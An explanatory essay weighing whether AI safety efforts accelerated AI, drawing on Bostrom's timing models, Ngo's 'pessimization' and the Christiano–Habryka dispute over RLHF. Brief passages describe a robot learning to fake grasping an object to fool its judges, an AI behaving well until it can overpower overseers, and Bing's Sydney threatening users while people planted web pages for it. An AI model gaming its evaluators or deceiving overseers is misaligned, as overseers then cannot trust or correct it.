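Matthew Barnett makes this case and has acted on it. He used to work at Epoch AI, and in 2025 he co-founded Mechanize, a company that openly aims to automate work. Some effective altruists felt betrayed, because Epoch had taken money from donors who wanted to understand AI's dangers. Barnett replied that Mechanize had separate funding and would make little use of his earlier work. Either way, he had argued in public against slowing AI down for years, so he didn't speed it up by accident, and the politician's syllogism doesn't describe him.

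Barnett expects advanced AI to bring faster medical progress and much greater prosperity to billions of people alive now. He gives little weight to effects in the very distant future because nobody can predict them. He says that experts can't agree on what a housing policy will do in twenty years, and that nobody would accept a ruinous war because of a calculation about the next billion years.

He would still accept some delays. He thinks a one-year delay would be clearly worthwhile if it cut the risk of human extinction by ten percentage points, but a ten-year delay that cut it by one point would not. A rough count of lives supports him on both. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026) puts deaths from all causes at 170,000 a day, or about 62 million a year. Ten points of risk to eight billion people amounts to 800 million expected deaths, far more than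 occur in a year. One point amounts to 80 million, far fewer than the 620 million that occur in a decade. On these figures, a year's delay breaks even if it lowers the risk by about 0.8 of a percentage point. The break-even reduction is probably smaller, since AI wouldn't prevent every death from the day it arrived.

The disagreement is therefore mostly about how much safer a year of delay would make AI. Barnett thinks the gain would be very small. In his view, aeroplanes, lifts and anaesthetics became safer because people used them, saw what went wrong and fixed it, and language models are improving in the same way. That is a good argument about failures that people survive and notice, but it doesn't apply to a system that could do irreparable harm the first time it failed, which is what the safety movement feared from the start.

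Barnett doubts that speeding up medical AI while slowing general-purpose AI would cure ageing. He argues that more spending on medical research in 1925 would not have produced MRI scanners, because they depended on other industries, such as large-scale helium liquefaction. He expects general-purpose AI agents to do far more for health than specialised tools, and thinks the abilities that make them useful also make them dangerous.

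### Bostrom's risky operation

In a 2026 paper, Bostrom compares humanity to a patient with severe heart disease, who may die on the operating table but will certainly die without the operation. He objects to comparing building superintelligence to playing Russian roulette. The paper surprised some readers, because his 2014 book *Superintelligence* did much to spread the fear of AI. The paper takes a "person-affecting" view, which counts only the interests of people who already exist, while an "impersonal" view would also count everyone who might be born later.

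In the simplest model in Bostrom's *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, people now have 40 years left on average. If superintelligence goes well, everyone keeps the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old, which gives a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If x is the chance that superintelligence kills everybody, launching it now raises life expectancy when (1 − x) × 1,400 is greater than 40, so x can be as high as 97%. If AI added only 20 years to people's lives, the limit would be 33%. Bostrom told a critic in the paper's forum discussion that calling a 97% risk "acceptable" could be highly misleading. The model leaves out, for example, how the benefits are distributed and the fact that most people value the first extra decade of life more than the hundredth.

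His next model lets people wait while safety research continues. It has four variables:

- p₀ is the chance that launching today would kill everyone.
- g is the fraction by which safety work reduces that chance each year. If g is 10%, a 20% risk falls to 18% after one year.
- m₀ is the yearly death rate before superintelligence, which he sets at 1/40.
- m₁ is the yearly death rate after a successful launch, which he sets at 1/1,400.

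With r = −ln(1 − g), the delay that gives people now alive the longest expected lives is

t* = (1/r) × ln[p₀(m₀ + r) / (m₀ − m₁)]

or no delay at all if the result is negative. The formula gives these delays:

| Risk if launched today | Risk falls 1% a year | Risk falls 10% a year | Risk falls 50% a year | Risk falls 90% a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | none | none | 7 months | 8 months |
| 20% | none | 8 months | 2.6 years | 1.3 years |
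| 50% | none | 9.4 years | 3.9 years | 1.7 years |
| 80% | 14.3 years | 13.8 years | 4.6 years | 1.9 years |

In this model, waiting another year to launch is worthwhile as long as the drop in the risk that the launch kills everyone outweighs the ordinary deaths during that year. The wait should be short if safety work is very fast, because it is soon finished, or very slow, because people die while the risk barely falls. If the risk falls by 10% a year, the best time to launch is when it reaches about 19%, however high it was at first.

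The results change a lot with the assumptions. With a 20% risk that falls by 10% a year, the best delay is eight months. If people value each future year 3% less than the one before, as Bostrom assumes in a later version, the best delay grows to about 2.6 years. If life after superintelligence is also twice as good as life now, the best delay is zero.

The assumed death rate matters even more. Bostrom converts a life expectancy of 40 years into a constant death rate of 2.5% a year, but 170,000 deaths a day is only about 0.8% of the world's population a year. Most people with 40 years left are unlikely to die soon, so the constant rate makes short delays look about three times as deadly as they are. Using 0.8% instead raises the best delay in the same example from eight months to nearly 11 years, or a little less if people's aging is included. This is a good reason to heed Bostrom's warning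 against relying on the exact numbers.

His more elaborate models separate the time until AGI exists from any pause between building it and releasing it widely. He expects safety research to go fastest just after AGI arrives, when researchers can study the real system and use it to help them. In many of his scenarios, the best policy, which he sums up as "swift to harbor, slow to berth", is to reach AGI sooner than would otherwise happen and then wait a few months or years before releasing it widely.

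This part of the paper bears most directly on the history of the labs, since it could justify their having hurried. But it justifies hurrying only if somebody can then stop, and Bostrom acknowledges that any leading developer is now only a few months ahead. He also says his analysis doesn't by itself support any particular policy.

There may be other ways to save the people who are dying. Bostrom writes that it might make sense to wait 50 years before launching AGI if researchers expected to slow ageing by 90% within five years without it. A commenter complained that he never estimates how likely such a breakthrough is, even though it would change his results so much. Bostrom replied, without giving a probability, that longevity research has progressed slowly so far and that AI short of superintelligence might speed it up.

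### Future people and fates worse than death

Jan Kulveit, whose research group held back its ideas in 2023, objected that even people alive today want more than long and pleasant lives, since they also want their children to be happy and the world not to end. Bostrom answered that people also want their parents to live, which favours haste. He agreed that a wish for the world to go on would need a separate analysis. He says the person-affecting view may deserve some weight alongside others, but doesn't claim that it is correct.

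Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, thought a view that counts only people alive now deserved almost no weight. By the same reasoning, he argued, earlier generations should have gambled everything on a tiny chance of immortality. Bostrom replied that governments behave more as if they served living citizens than as if they served all possible future people equally. Habryka accepted that people care less about the future than the present, but said this is very different from not minding if humanity dies out. The distinction matters because a modest concern for later generations changes the result.

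Another commenter tested this by rerunning Bostrom's model. With a 20% risk that falls by 10% a year, a purely self-interested population waits eight months and can expect to live 1,120 years. A population willing to give up a tenth of that for future generations, leaving about 1,000 years, waits 11 years. By then the risk has fallen to about 6%, a third of its level at eight months.

Bostrom himself once made the best-known argument for putting future people first. In *Astronomical Waste* (2003), he reasoned that a civilisation spread across space could contain so many people that even a tiny reduction in extinction risk would be worth more than any gain in speed. Barnett answers that this argument applies better to an asteroid than to AI. An asteroid could leave the Earth lifeless, but AI systems that destroyed humanity would still exist and might build a civilisation of their own. He thinks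 that outcome would be a disaster for the eight billion people now alive, but not the loss of all future life.

Barnett's answer depends on the AI civilisation being worth having. Some philosophers doubt that machines could be conscious, in which case there might be nobody in it to enjoy anything. Barnett sees no reason why consciousness should require biology. Even if he is right, machines that had just killed everyone seem unlikely to build a good society. He also argues that a delay would matter much only if it permanently changed the distant future, and that nobody can show that it would. But the effects of hurrying are just as uncertain.

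In both men's models, the worst AI could do is cause death. One commenter on Bostrom's paper fears instead that powerful people will make AI obey them and use it to keep everyone else in servitude forever. Another replied that nobody will need servants once machines do everything better, and the first answered that the powerful enjoy dominance for its own sake.

Outcomes worse than death make a large difference to Bostrom's simplest model. If the bad outcome is 1,400 years of misery instead of death, and the misery is as bad as the good outcome is good, the highest risk worth taking falls from 97% to about 49%. If the misery is ten times as intense, the limit falls to about 9%. Nobody knows how likely such outcomes are, but anyone who thinks they are a serious possibility can't use the 97% figure.

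Bostrom expects older people to favour an earlier launch than younger people do, because they have less time to wait. But the Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström, who is 58, calls accelerationism "abhorrent" in present circumstances and fears that AI will kill him before he turns 65.

### Whether anyone would use the extra time well

Landau-Taylor thinks American institutions are getting worse, so he rejects the assumption behind calls for delay, that society will handle AGI better in 2032, say, than in 2027. He would have trusted Eisenhower's administration with a new technology more than Obama's, and Obama's more than Biden's, and he expects people in ten years to look back on Biden's as relatively competent. If the decline continues, a delay of five or ten years would leave AGI to a less capable government.

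He thinks that institutions decline and recover in long cycles, and that nobody knows when in a cycle AGI will arrive. An arbitrary delay could therefore move it to a worse period as easily as to a better one. He would rather people worked on making governments, universities and companies more competent, since that would help whenever AGI came, and even if it never did.

In Bostrom's terms, Landau-Taylor argues that the risk may not fall with time and could rise. If so, there is no reason to wait unless the risk is so high that nobody should ever launch. But general competence is only one thing that affects the risk. Researchers can learn how to test and control AI systems while the government around them deteriorates, and governments can learn about one subject while getting worse at others. The labs' scaling policies and California's SB 53 are weak, but they are improvements that came with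 time.

Landau-Taylor complains that supporters of delay never explain why going slower would lead to more care. One possible reason is that delay would allow more years of alignment research, though he is right that nobody has shown how many years would be enough. His point about cycles doesn't favour acceleration, because it would make the benefit of an earlier date as uncertain as that of a later one.

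### Effective accelerationism

Effective accelerationism, or e/acc, is an online movement that began in 2022 and whose name is a joke at the expense of effective altruism. One of its founding texts, the pseudonymous *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets*, argues from physics that the universe favours systems that capture and use more energy, that life and markets are examples, and that people should help the process along. It expresses no particular attachment to biological life and predicts that intelligence will continue in other forms. The investor Marc Andreessen gave the movement a more conventional text, *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* (2023), which says that slowing AI down will lead to deaths and likens those deaths to murder.

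Andreessen makes the same claim as Barnett but without the numbers, which Barnett can use to say which delays he would accept. The argument from physics is weaker. Even if the universe tends towards greater use of energy, that doesn't make the tendency good, any more than the certainty of death makes dying good. And people who want AI to cure their parents have no reason to welcome a process that might replace them.

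### What remains of Ngo's complaint

Ngo allows that acceleration may not have been bad for the world. If historians eventually concluded that the early start saved millions of lives, the charge of damaging the world would fail, but Ngo's main charge, pessimization, would stand. There would still be good reason not to trust the judgment of the people who sped AI up, just as a patient who happens to be cured by the wrong drug has good reason to find another doctor.

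The complaint is therefore about whether these people are reliable. If they believed a race would be disastrous and then helped start one, they either misjudged the effects of their actions or found reasons not to think about them. A good result wouldn't show they had corrected this fault, and some of them now run companies whose decisions could matter far more than those made in 2015. Even someone who is glad AI came early would have reason to want outside checks on their promises.

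The charge doesn't apply to everyone who sped AI up. Barnett said what he wanted and then worked towards it. Thiel showed no sign of wanting to slow AI down when he invested in DeepMind. Amodei is a harder case, because only half of his plan for GPT-3 worked.

Ngo has also accepted some limits to the idea. Replying to *“Pessimization” is Just Ordinary Failure*, he agreed that people could use the word to demoralise anyone who tries something difficult and fails. He doesn't want fear of backfiring to be anyone's guiding principle, and would rather people cultivated virtues, such as courage and integrity, that make backfiring less likely. He hopes to describe the mechanisms of pessimization more precisely, and said that if he can't, this should count against the concept.

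## The case that these were ordinary mistakes, and rules for deciding when to act

Ngo has sketched three of the mechanisms of pessimization, in which people end up with the opposite of what they wanted. In direct pessimization, an enemy sets out to hurt them, perhaps for revenge or to carry out a threat. In indirect pessimization, their own efforts help other people do what they feared, though those people may bear them no ill will. In perverse pessimization, a group that claims to want something works against it.

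### How a group can defeat its own purpose

Warning people about a danger can lead to indirect pessimization, and so can building a tool to guard against that danger. Someone who wants to prevent the creation of mirror life (organisms built from mirror-image versions of the usual biological molecules) has to explain what it is, and the explanation may give somebody the idea of making it. Ngo argues that a machine for deflecting asteroids might be more likely to cause a collision through misuse than to prevent one, because dangerous asteroids so rarely hit the Earth.

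Like Landau-Taylor, he thinks early warnings about AGI backfired in this way, because the advocates had few practical suggestions for reducing the danger and so much of the interest they aroused went into founding labs. He suspects that the tests researchers design to stop companies from developing dangerous abilities will also help the companies develop them faster.

Ngo's explanation of why people overlook such effects resembles the politician's syllogism. The more people fear failure, the more urgently they feel that something must be done, and the less willing they are to imagine how their actions could make matters worse. Groups that discourage self-criticism make such harm even harder to imagine.

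Ngo gives two main causes of perverse pessimization. The first is fear of success. An organisation that exists to solve a problem may lose its money and purpose if somebody else solves it, so its members have a reason to resist outside solutions. The second is that people can show their power by defying their own group's values. His example is Gerald Ratner, the head of a British jewellery chain, who publicly called his own products "total crap". If enough powerful people behave like this, newcomers learn to punish anyone who takes the group's stated aims seriously.

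The history of the AI labs fits indirect pessimization much better than perverse pessimization. Warnings, introductions and donations clearly helped the labs get started, but there is little sign that people in the safety movement were afraid of AI becoming safe. This affects how much blame they deserve, because people can pessimize indirectly with entirely good motives.

### The reply that movements often just fail

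*“Pessimization” is Just Ordinary Failure*, a 2025 reply to Ngo, explains the same cases without any special mechanism. Activists usually take on problems that have strong forces behind them, and they often lose. An outsider who later sees that the activists were involved with the people who made the problem worse may conclude that the activists caused it. Activists also sometimes make serious mistakes, and in some fields a single one can undo all their good work. Once a cause is popular, opportunists use it for their own ends.

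The Bolsheviks, for example, wanted to end the rule of a small, tyrannical class in a country where such classes tended to regain power. They misunderstood how economies and power work, and then Stalin used communism to make himself a dictator. In AI, many people heard that the technology would be enormously important but missed the part about the danger, and some businessmen talked about safety to get grants.

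The reply also explains why such errors are hard to avoid. Suppose activists want to stop an oil refinery on a wetland. They can seek allies among people who worry about carbon emissions, care about wildlife, or like the countryside, as well as neighbours who dislike noise and people who oppose big companies whatever they do. The activists don't know how many of these groups they need. If they recruit the people who like the countryside, they may be fighting them over a solar farm a year later.

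According to the reply, Ngo wrongly compares real movements with an imaginary one that never makes mistakes, when he should compare them with whoever would have taken their place. By that standard, the reply rates the Bolsheviks as probably worse than the average alternative revolution, but the AI safety movement as much better than its likely replacement. Without the movement, the people thinking about advanced AI since about 2004 would have been optimistic futurists who hardly noticed the risks.

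This is the right comparison for deciding whether the world would have been better off without the movement, but nobody knows what the replacement would have done. Optimists would have been less careful. They might also have been slower, because fear of what Google would do with AI helped persuade Musk to fund OpenAI, and optimists would not have raised that fear with him. A less careful movement with less money could have done either more harm or less.

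The verdict also depends on what the safety movement is compared with. Suppose that, by the time AI reached its present abilities, researchers would have solved a tenth of the alignment problem with no safety movement, had solved two tenths with the real one, and would have solved three tenths with one whose members all avoided capabilities work. Compared with no movement, the real one did good, but only half as much as it could have.

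Commenters on *What just happened?* disagreed about which comparison the word "pessimized" implies. One thought it should mean that a group left things worse than if it had done nothing, since otherwise one could accuse effective altruists of pessimizing animal welfare merely because many of them chose to work on something else. Another answered that people who promised to advance alignment faster than capabilities, and then mostly advanced capabilities, deserve less trust whatever the total effect. He added that the movement had gradually shifted towards putting its own members in positions of power. He found this more suspicious than a switch from helping farm animals to preventing pandemics, because the people making the change benefited from it.

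### What Ngo gave up and what he kept

Ngo agreed that accusations of pessimization could demoralise people. He also recognised the objection about imaginary movements as one he had made himself, against Scott Alexander's idea of "Moloch", a name for the way competition can drive people to results that none of them wants. He had criticised that idea for comparing real failures of coordination with a world of perfect coordination. He now thinks that people should not use either pessimization or Moloch as a direct guide to action.

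He still maintains that the failures have something in common that deserves a name. He doesn't think activists are especially prone to them. He expects that law firms often betray their professed respect for the law, though this surprises people less. His critic has partly come round to his view, and now reads the concept as a prediction that virtues such as courage and honesty, or something like them, would prevent most of these failures. Nobody has yet tested that prediction.

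Ngo conceded more in the discussion of his history of the labs. His case there rests mainly on how one-sided people's arguments were and how seldom they revised them, and less on whether acceleration did harm overall. A commenter pointed out that Yudkowsky, one of the field's harshest critics, had praised an early OpenAI paper on training models from human feedback. Ngo called this surprising and said it moved him a little towards thinking that the work was a reasonable bet that only looks bad in hindsight, which is close to what his opponents mean by an ordinary mistake.

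Another commenter thought that honest disagreement explains more than bias does. Someone who expects AI systems to do nine tenths of the work of aligning later systems will worry less about making AI more capable. Ngo doesn't regard the people he criticises as worse than others. He writes that alignment researchers think about their effect on the world more earnestly than any other community of similar size, so he expects some of them to learn from what happened.

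One way to test the two explanations is to look at the direction of the mistakes. If they came from bad luck and poor judgement, some should be too cautious and others too hasty. If ambition distorted people's judgement, most should favour whatever brought those people money and influence.

### The cost of holding back

*I Would Have Solved Alignment, But I Was Worried*, an essay online by May 2024, accuses the safety movement of this excess of caution. It criticizes "individual withdrawal", in which people who worry about AI stay out of the field or keep their work secret, but not action by governments or agreements between labs. Governments can restrain a whole industry, whereas withdrawal affects only people who were already worried.

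The best example is the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which in 2018 stopped publishing most of its research by default. Its researchers even avoided discussing their work with alignment researchers elsewhere, in case their way of thinking spread to OpenAI and made its models more capable. One of them later said they had been "overly cautious", hadn't had enough evidence for this fear and should have shared more. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz has gone further, advising worried readers against funding AI companies and expressing reservations about building applications on AI models.

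Like the labs' defenders, the essay argues that worried insiders make politicians take the danger seriously and that safety research needs access to strong models. It adds that labs run by people who don't worry would hire fewer alignment researchers.

Suppose a lab hires 100 people from a pool of 1,000 equally skilled candidates, 200 of whom worry about catastrophic risk. On average, 20 of the people it hires will be worried. If 160 of the worried candidates refuse to apply, 40 remain in a pool of 840, and the average falls to about five. The lab still has 100 people and works just as fast. Refusing to apply slows the lab only if the people who refuse are hard to replace.

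The same process can silence people, because those who take warnings about doing harm seriously are more likely to be put off than those who ignore them. The warnings therefore have the most effect on people who didn't need them as much. *“Pessimization” is Just Ordinary Failure* makes this complaint about Ngo's concept, predicting that it would discourage well-read people who might have done better than whoever replaced them.

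A critic of the essay on caution accepted most of these drawbacks but rejected its advice to stop thinking about acceleration altogether. He weighs each case, because an action can speed AI up trivially while making it much safer, or the reverse. If he has an idea that AGI's builders will need anyway, he keeps it to himself until somebody else publishes it, and then feels free to discuss what it means for safety. He finds these decisions stressful and says he will never know whether he made them correctly.

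The movement made mistakes through both caution and haste, which supports the view that they were ordinary ones. Some members kept alignment ideas from one another while others were making language models a hundred times larger. But the cautious people mostly worked in small organisations with little money, and those who hurried came to run large companies. The hasty mistakes therefore had larger effects, even if the errors of judgement were evenly balanced.

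### Eight ways to make things worse

Acceleration is only one of the ways in which safety work could do harm. Schmied (2026), in *A brief list of ways AI safety efforts could be net negative*, gives eight that he takes seriously:

- Bad regulation could concentrate power in too few hands, spread dangerous technology too widely or make war between great powers more likely.
- Activists could turn people against their cause.
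- Keeping AI under human control could help a human tyrant, who might be worse than an AI in charge.
- Attempts to control AI systems could make those systems hostile.
- The systems might have morally important interests of their own, which controlling them could harm.
- Weak safety work could make dangerous products look safe.
- As the field grows and becomes more professional, its members could become less honest.
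- Safety work could speed AI up, as it did when it contributed to the founding of the three labs.

He leaves out some familiar worries, such as losing credibility if predictions of doom fail, because he doesn't think they matter much. Readers suggested others. One reader feared that people convinced AI would kill everyone might resort to violence, and another feared that the movement could delay or prevent great benefits.

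Schmied puts the chance that AI safety work has been good on balance so far at "maybe 60%", and says he would easily change this number. He quotes Holden Karnofsky, who joined OpenAI's board in return for Open Philanthropy's grant. Karnofsky expects his own work to have only slightly better than even odds of doing good, and says he has to live with that.

An estimate of 60% doesn't by itself justify carrying on. If the harm in the bad cases would be one and a half times the benefit in the good ones, the two cancel out (0.4 × 1.5 = 0.6). The estimate also covers people whose work carries different risks, such as a theorist who publishes little, a campaigner and an engineer at a frontier lab, and each of them needs a way to judge particular decisions.

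### Rules for a particular decision

Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg recommend countering the unilateralist's curse by leaning towards the group's judgment. If others could have taken a step but haven't, someone considering it should treat their restraint as a reason to think again and, if possible, discuss it with them first.

Ngo proposes that people choose as if they were deciding for many others in a similar position, because other people copy what they see and people who think alike tend to decide alike. He also argues that overestimating one's influence is safer than underestimating it, because people who underestimate it have larger effects than they realise. He thinks people who followed this rule would be less likely to join a harmful organisation in the hope of limiting the damage, or to race because they consider themselves the good side. He admits that they would miss some real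 opportunities.

The rule can also support the opposite conclusion. The commenter imagined everyone worried about AI staying out of the industry, and disliked the result. One reader noticed that this was Ngo's own method. Choosing for everyone still requires forecasting what would happen if everyone made that choice, and the two sides disagree about the forecast.

Ngo also wants people to say publicly which beliefs their decisions depend on, and to acknowledge when events disprove one of those beliefs or when they come to rely on a different one. He wants individuals to do this because no particular person has to answer for an organisation's statement. Sam Marks of Anthropic did something like this in his reply to Ngo. He wrote that he would have made the same choices in Paul Christiano's place, and that if those choices turned out to have made things worse, he should change his own work.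 He suggested testing whether he is merely helping Anthropic to win by asking whether he would be glad for every AI developer to have his research. He volunteered that he has been publishing less recently and that this may be a bad sign.

Ngo would go further and assume that anyone who defends a decision with hard-to-judge counterfactuals is rationalising, unless they have shown a good deal of integrity. One commenter objected that such a strict norm would rule out too many good plans and demand too much conformity. Another thought that people who fear rationalisation should favour standard methods that others can check, like those in economics, rather than virtues that everybody weighs differently.

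The last rule is to be willing at times to give up money, prestige or power. Ngo trusts such sacrifices more than donations or a vegan diet, which he thinks show altruism but not integrity. He gives the most credit to people who criticise the powerful when few around them do. He also praises MIRI for its secrecy, a policy that one of its own researchers came to regret. A sacrifice can show that people are sincere, but they may still be wrong about what it achieves.

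### A job offer in 2021

Suppose early in 2021 OpenAI offers a job to a safety researcher who could otherwise do theoretical work at a university for much less money. OpenAI is already selling access to GPT-3, and several senior staff have just left because they don't trust its leadership. ChatGPT won't be released for almost two years. Ngo faced a similar choice. He had left DeepMind in 2020 to do conceptual research at Cambridge for less money and prestige, and he joined OpenAI the following year.

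Deferring to the group gives no clear answer. Many worried researchers had already taken such jobs, so there is no general restraint to learn from, and opinion in the field was mostly favourable. The rule gives clearer guidance on what the researcher does next, and there it conflicts directly with Ngo's view. Hardly anyone was criticising OpenAI in public in 2021, although many people could have. Someone who deferred to them would have kept quiet, whereas Ngo thinks this silence was one of the movement's worst failures.

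To apply Ngo's rule of choosing for everyone, a researcher must first decide who "everyone" is. If it means all safety researchers with offers from frontier labs, accepting would send much of a small field into three companies, and the rule probably favours refusing. If it means only those who will study the risks of existing models and refuse to work on products, accepting looks much better. But a new employee can't be sure of staying in the narrower group. That year OpenAI had a project to let its models browse the web, and its leader argued that models that could look things up would be more honest. Several alignment researchers joined, and the project became a direct predecessor of ChatGPT. A researcher on the wider team says he told them at the time that the argument was poor, and worked on something else.

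The researcher could state her reasons in public whether or not she takes the job. If she accepts, she could announce that she will leave if OpenAI releases a product that makes its rivals hurry, or if it moves her from safety research to products. When ChatGPT launched, she would then have had to resign or explain why she was staying. However, few people want to begin a job by announcing what would make them quit. The rule also reveals only the reasons that people are willing to admit. Ngo would have found it hard to announce in advance that he was joining largely to be close to power.

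Judged by willingness to give up money, the university was the better choice in 2021, but OpenAI would have been the better choice in 2015. The researchers who joined OpenAI at its founding turned down larger offers from DeepMind, and in doing so helped start a competitor. The rule can also apply long after the original decision, as it did for Daniel Kokotajlo, who took a job at OpenAI and made his sacrifice when he left.

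One commenter was glad, on balance, that Kokotajlo had worked at OpenAI, but would strongly advise a typical trainee in AI safety against taking even a policy job there. Kokotajlo's success is a weak guide for other people, since those who joined and gradually came to agree with their employer get much less attention. Ngo thinks most of the benefit of his and Kokotajlo's time at OpenAI came from learning to deal with people who were working against them. He doubts that either of them planned this, and his impression is that most alignment researchers there became worse at dealing with such people.

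On the reasoning in the reply to Ngo, the question is presumably what the researcher would do in the job that her replacement wouldn't. Ngo would ask what happens if all the possible replacements reason as she does. His question mattered more for the pace of AI in 2021, when the most likely replacement was another worried researcher. Yet he doubts that any advice would have changed his younger self's mind unless he had also seen prestigious institutions fail first-hand and had some money of his own.

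## Whether safety research speeds up capabilities

Many of the safety researchers who joined OpenAI worked on reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model on people's judgements of its answers. They meant it as a first step towards aligning much more capable systems. It also became a standard way of turning a language model into a product, so critics often use it as their main example of safety research that sped up AI.

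### How RLHF works

A newly trained language model predicts which words are likely to come next in a text. If someone types a question, the model may answer it, or it may continue with more questions, since lists of questions are common on the internet. RLHF usually changes this in three stages:

1. People write good answers to a set of prompts, and developers train the model to imitate them.
2. The model writes several answers to each of a new set of prompts, and people rank them. Developers use the rankings to train a second model, the reward model, which gives any answer a score.
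3. The language model writes many more answers, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the language model so that high-scoring answers become more likely.

In the second stage, the reward model learns scores r that fit the formula

P(people prefer A to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

If answer A scores one point more than answer B, people should prefer A 73% of the time. If it scores two points more, they should prefer it 88% of the time.

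The third stage tries to maximise

r(x, y) − β × ln[π(y|x) / π₀(y|x)]

Here x is the prompt, y is the answer, π is the probability that the model now gives that answer, π₀ is the probability that it gave that answer before this stage, and β sets the size of the penalty for moving away from the earlier model. Without a penalty, the model can drift towards strange answers that the reward model overrates.

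The method works because people can often recognise a good answer more easily than they can define one. But it rewards whatever looks good to the person judging. In an early OpenAI experiment, a simulated robot hand that was supposed to grasp an object learned to hover between the object and the camera, so that it only appeared to be grasping it.

### From simulated robots to ChatGPT

Paul Christiano (2023) writes in *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* that he always expected simple versions of RLHF to run into trouble, because people can't always judge the consequences of what an AI does, and an AI might behave well only until it could overpower its overseers. He wanted to get the basic method working so that researchers could study improvements to it, such as debate between AI systems.

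He first wrote about the idea in 2015 and joined OpenAI full-time in 2017. Most researchers he talked to thought that human judgements were too expensive to train AI with. He considered using simulated judgements, but his manager, Dario Amodei, persuaded him that real ones would be more convincing. In the resulting 2017 paper, he and researchers at DeepMind taught a simulated robot to do a backflip from about 900 human comparisons, which took less than an hour to collect.

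Christiano wanted to use the method on language models next. He tried a prototype that year with Alec Radford, but the model was too weak. Geoffrey Irving then built a larger team, which finished its first RLHF project on language models in 2019. The project required the team to build a lot of software for training large language models while their colleagues worked on GPT-2. After Irving left for DeepMind, Christiano took over the team. In 2020 it trained a model to summarise Reddit posts, and people preferred its summaries to those of a model ten times larger that had learned only by imitation. Christiano thought the method now seemed ready for use in products, and some of the team began applying it to them. He left at the start of 2021.

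OpenAI's next two projects were WebGPT, a model that browsed the web, and InstructGPT, a model that followed written instructions. Several alignment researchers had joined the WebGPT project. When OpenAI launched ChatGPT, it said it had trained the model with the same methods as InstructGPT but had added conversations to the data.

The other two labs were doing similar work. Anthropic's first papers, in December 2021 and April 2022, were about training a helpful and harmless assistant. In the second, RLHF lowered small models' scores on standard tests but often raised those of large ones. In September 2022, DeepMind described Sparrow, a chatbot that looked up evidence with Google and was trained with human feedback to follow 23 rules. People who tried to make it break a rule succeeded 8% of the time.

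### What the InstructGPT comparison measured

OpenAI's InstructGPT paper of March 2022 contains the best-known evidence that RLHF makes models more useful. OpenAI hired about 40 contractors to write and rank answers, mostly to prompts its customers had submitted. It tested the models on prompts from customers whose data it had not used in training. The contractors preferred the answers of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters to those of the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion.

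Contractors preferred InstructGPT to GPT-3 85% of the time when the models were the same size, and 71% of the time when GPT-3's prompt included examples of good answers. Contractors who had not contributed any training data had similar preferences, so the model had not just learned the tastes of the people who trained it.

This was very useful to a company because a model about 135 times smaller costs much less to run, and the RLHF training of the largest InstructGPT took less than 2% of the computing power used to train GPT-3.

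But this doesn't mean the small model had become more capable than the large one. The contractors judged how well each model did what customers asked, and GPT-3 often failed at this even when it had the necessary knowledge. RLHF also made the models worse at some standard tests, such as translation, until OpenAI mixed ordinary text back into the training. RLHF seems to have brought out abilities the models already had.

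The comparison is even less informative about when AGI will arrive. To get from the contractors' preferences to a date, one would need to know how much investment the better answers attracted, how much research that money bought, and how soon another company would have found something equally good. OpenAI also tested models trained only to imitate answers that contractors had written. Contractors liked these less than the RLHF models but much more than plain GPT-3, so a company without RLHF would still have had a fairly good method.

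### How many weeks did it cost?

Christiano still thinks he was right to work on RLHF, and that his work hardly affected how fast AI developed. In his view, imitation works nearly as well as RLHF, other companies would soon have adopted RLHF anyway, and safety researchers were a small part of the field and weren't trying to speed it up.

He guesses that his work at OpenAI from 2017 to 2020, including his part in training early language models, put him among the 100 people who accelerated AI most, though not among the top ten. He estimates the effect at a few tenths of a percent of the field's progress over that period, or perhaps a few days. The two figures agree, since 0.3% of four years is a little over four days.

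Oliver Habryka of LessWrong replied that RLHF was almost the only difference between GPT-3 and ChatGPT. He estimated that ChatGPT had the same effect as about $10 billion of extra investment in AI, and credited RLHF with at least half of that effect. He had argued for two years that RLHF was removing an obstacle to selling AI. He said that defenders of the research had denied this while also saying that nobody else was likely to do the work.

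Habryka and Christiano disagreed less about the money than they had thought. Habryka was counting all AI spending, which he put at $200 billion to $500 billion for 2023, and Christiano agreed that ChatGPT might have raised this by 2% to 5%. Christiano estimated that AGI would have come one to four weeks later if OpenAI had not released ChatGPT. Habryka estimated 8 to 16 weeks. He thought the new money would go more directly into AGI research than most AI spending, and he saw a small chance that ChatGPT had made the race much worse.

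These figures are for ChatGPT as a whole. If RLHF accounted for half of Habryka's estimate, it brought AGI forward by four to eight weeks. Christiano would attribute much less to it. He thinks ChatGPT succeeded mainly because it was easy to use and the public, who hadn't noticed how good language models had become, could talk to it directly. People would have noticed by the release of GPT-4 at the latest.

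Two comparisons help show how much RLHF mattered. OpenAI trained the GPT-3 model text-davinci-002 to imitate answers that people had rated highly, then used full RLHF for its successor, text-davinci-003. Christiano had seen tests that showed a modest improvement. A commenter on *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* had found conversation with text-davinci-002 unimpressive and thought ChatGPT was clearly better on the day it came out. But OpenAI may have changed other things between the models, including their training text.

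The other comparison is with the chatbot, internally named Sydney, that Microsoft added to its Bing search engine in February 2023. It insulted and threatened some users. Habryka cited a guess that Microsoft had trained it without RLHF, and said that the lack of RLHF had made it commercially unviable. Another commenter thought Microsoft had simply trained it badly, since it repeated itself in ways that older models without RLHF did not. Users were also planting web pages for it to find. The case is too muddled to show how much RLHF is worth, but it suggests that tests of average quality can miss what matters most to a company. One participant guessed that RLHF does less to produce good answers than to prevent terrible ones, which could decide whether a company is willing to release a chatbot.

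Habryka also pointed out that the only other company with its own RLHF system for products was Anthropic, where many people had come from OpenAI. DeepMind's Sparrow isn't a counterexample, because Irving helped lead that project. There is little evidence of how soon a company without these people would have adopted the method. Still, a very long delay seems unlikely, given how much money a better chatbot could make.

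Another critic argued that Christiano's work did no good if others would have developed RLHF anyway, and did harm by speeding AI up if they wouldn't have. Christiano answered that doing something sooner and in a different way can matter even if it would have happened eventually, and that one has to weigh the harm against the benefit. This is right, but it means the benefit also has to come from having RLHF earlier. He admits that this benefit was smaller than he had expected, because he had hoped more advanced methods such as debate would start working on fairly small models and was wrong by a factor of about 100. He says the best argument against the work's value is that researchers could have waited for others to develop RLHF and meanwhile studied something that worked on smaller models.

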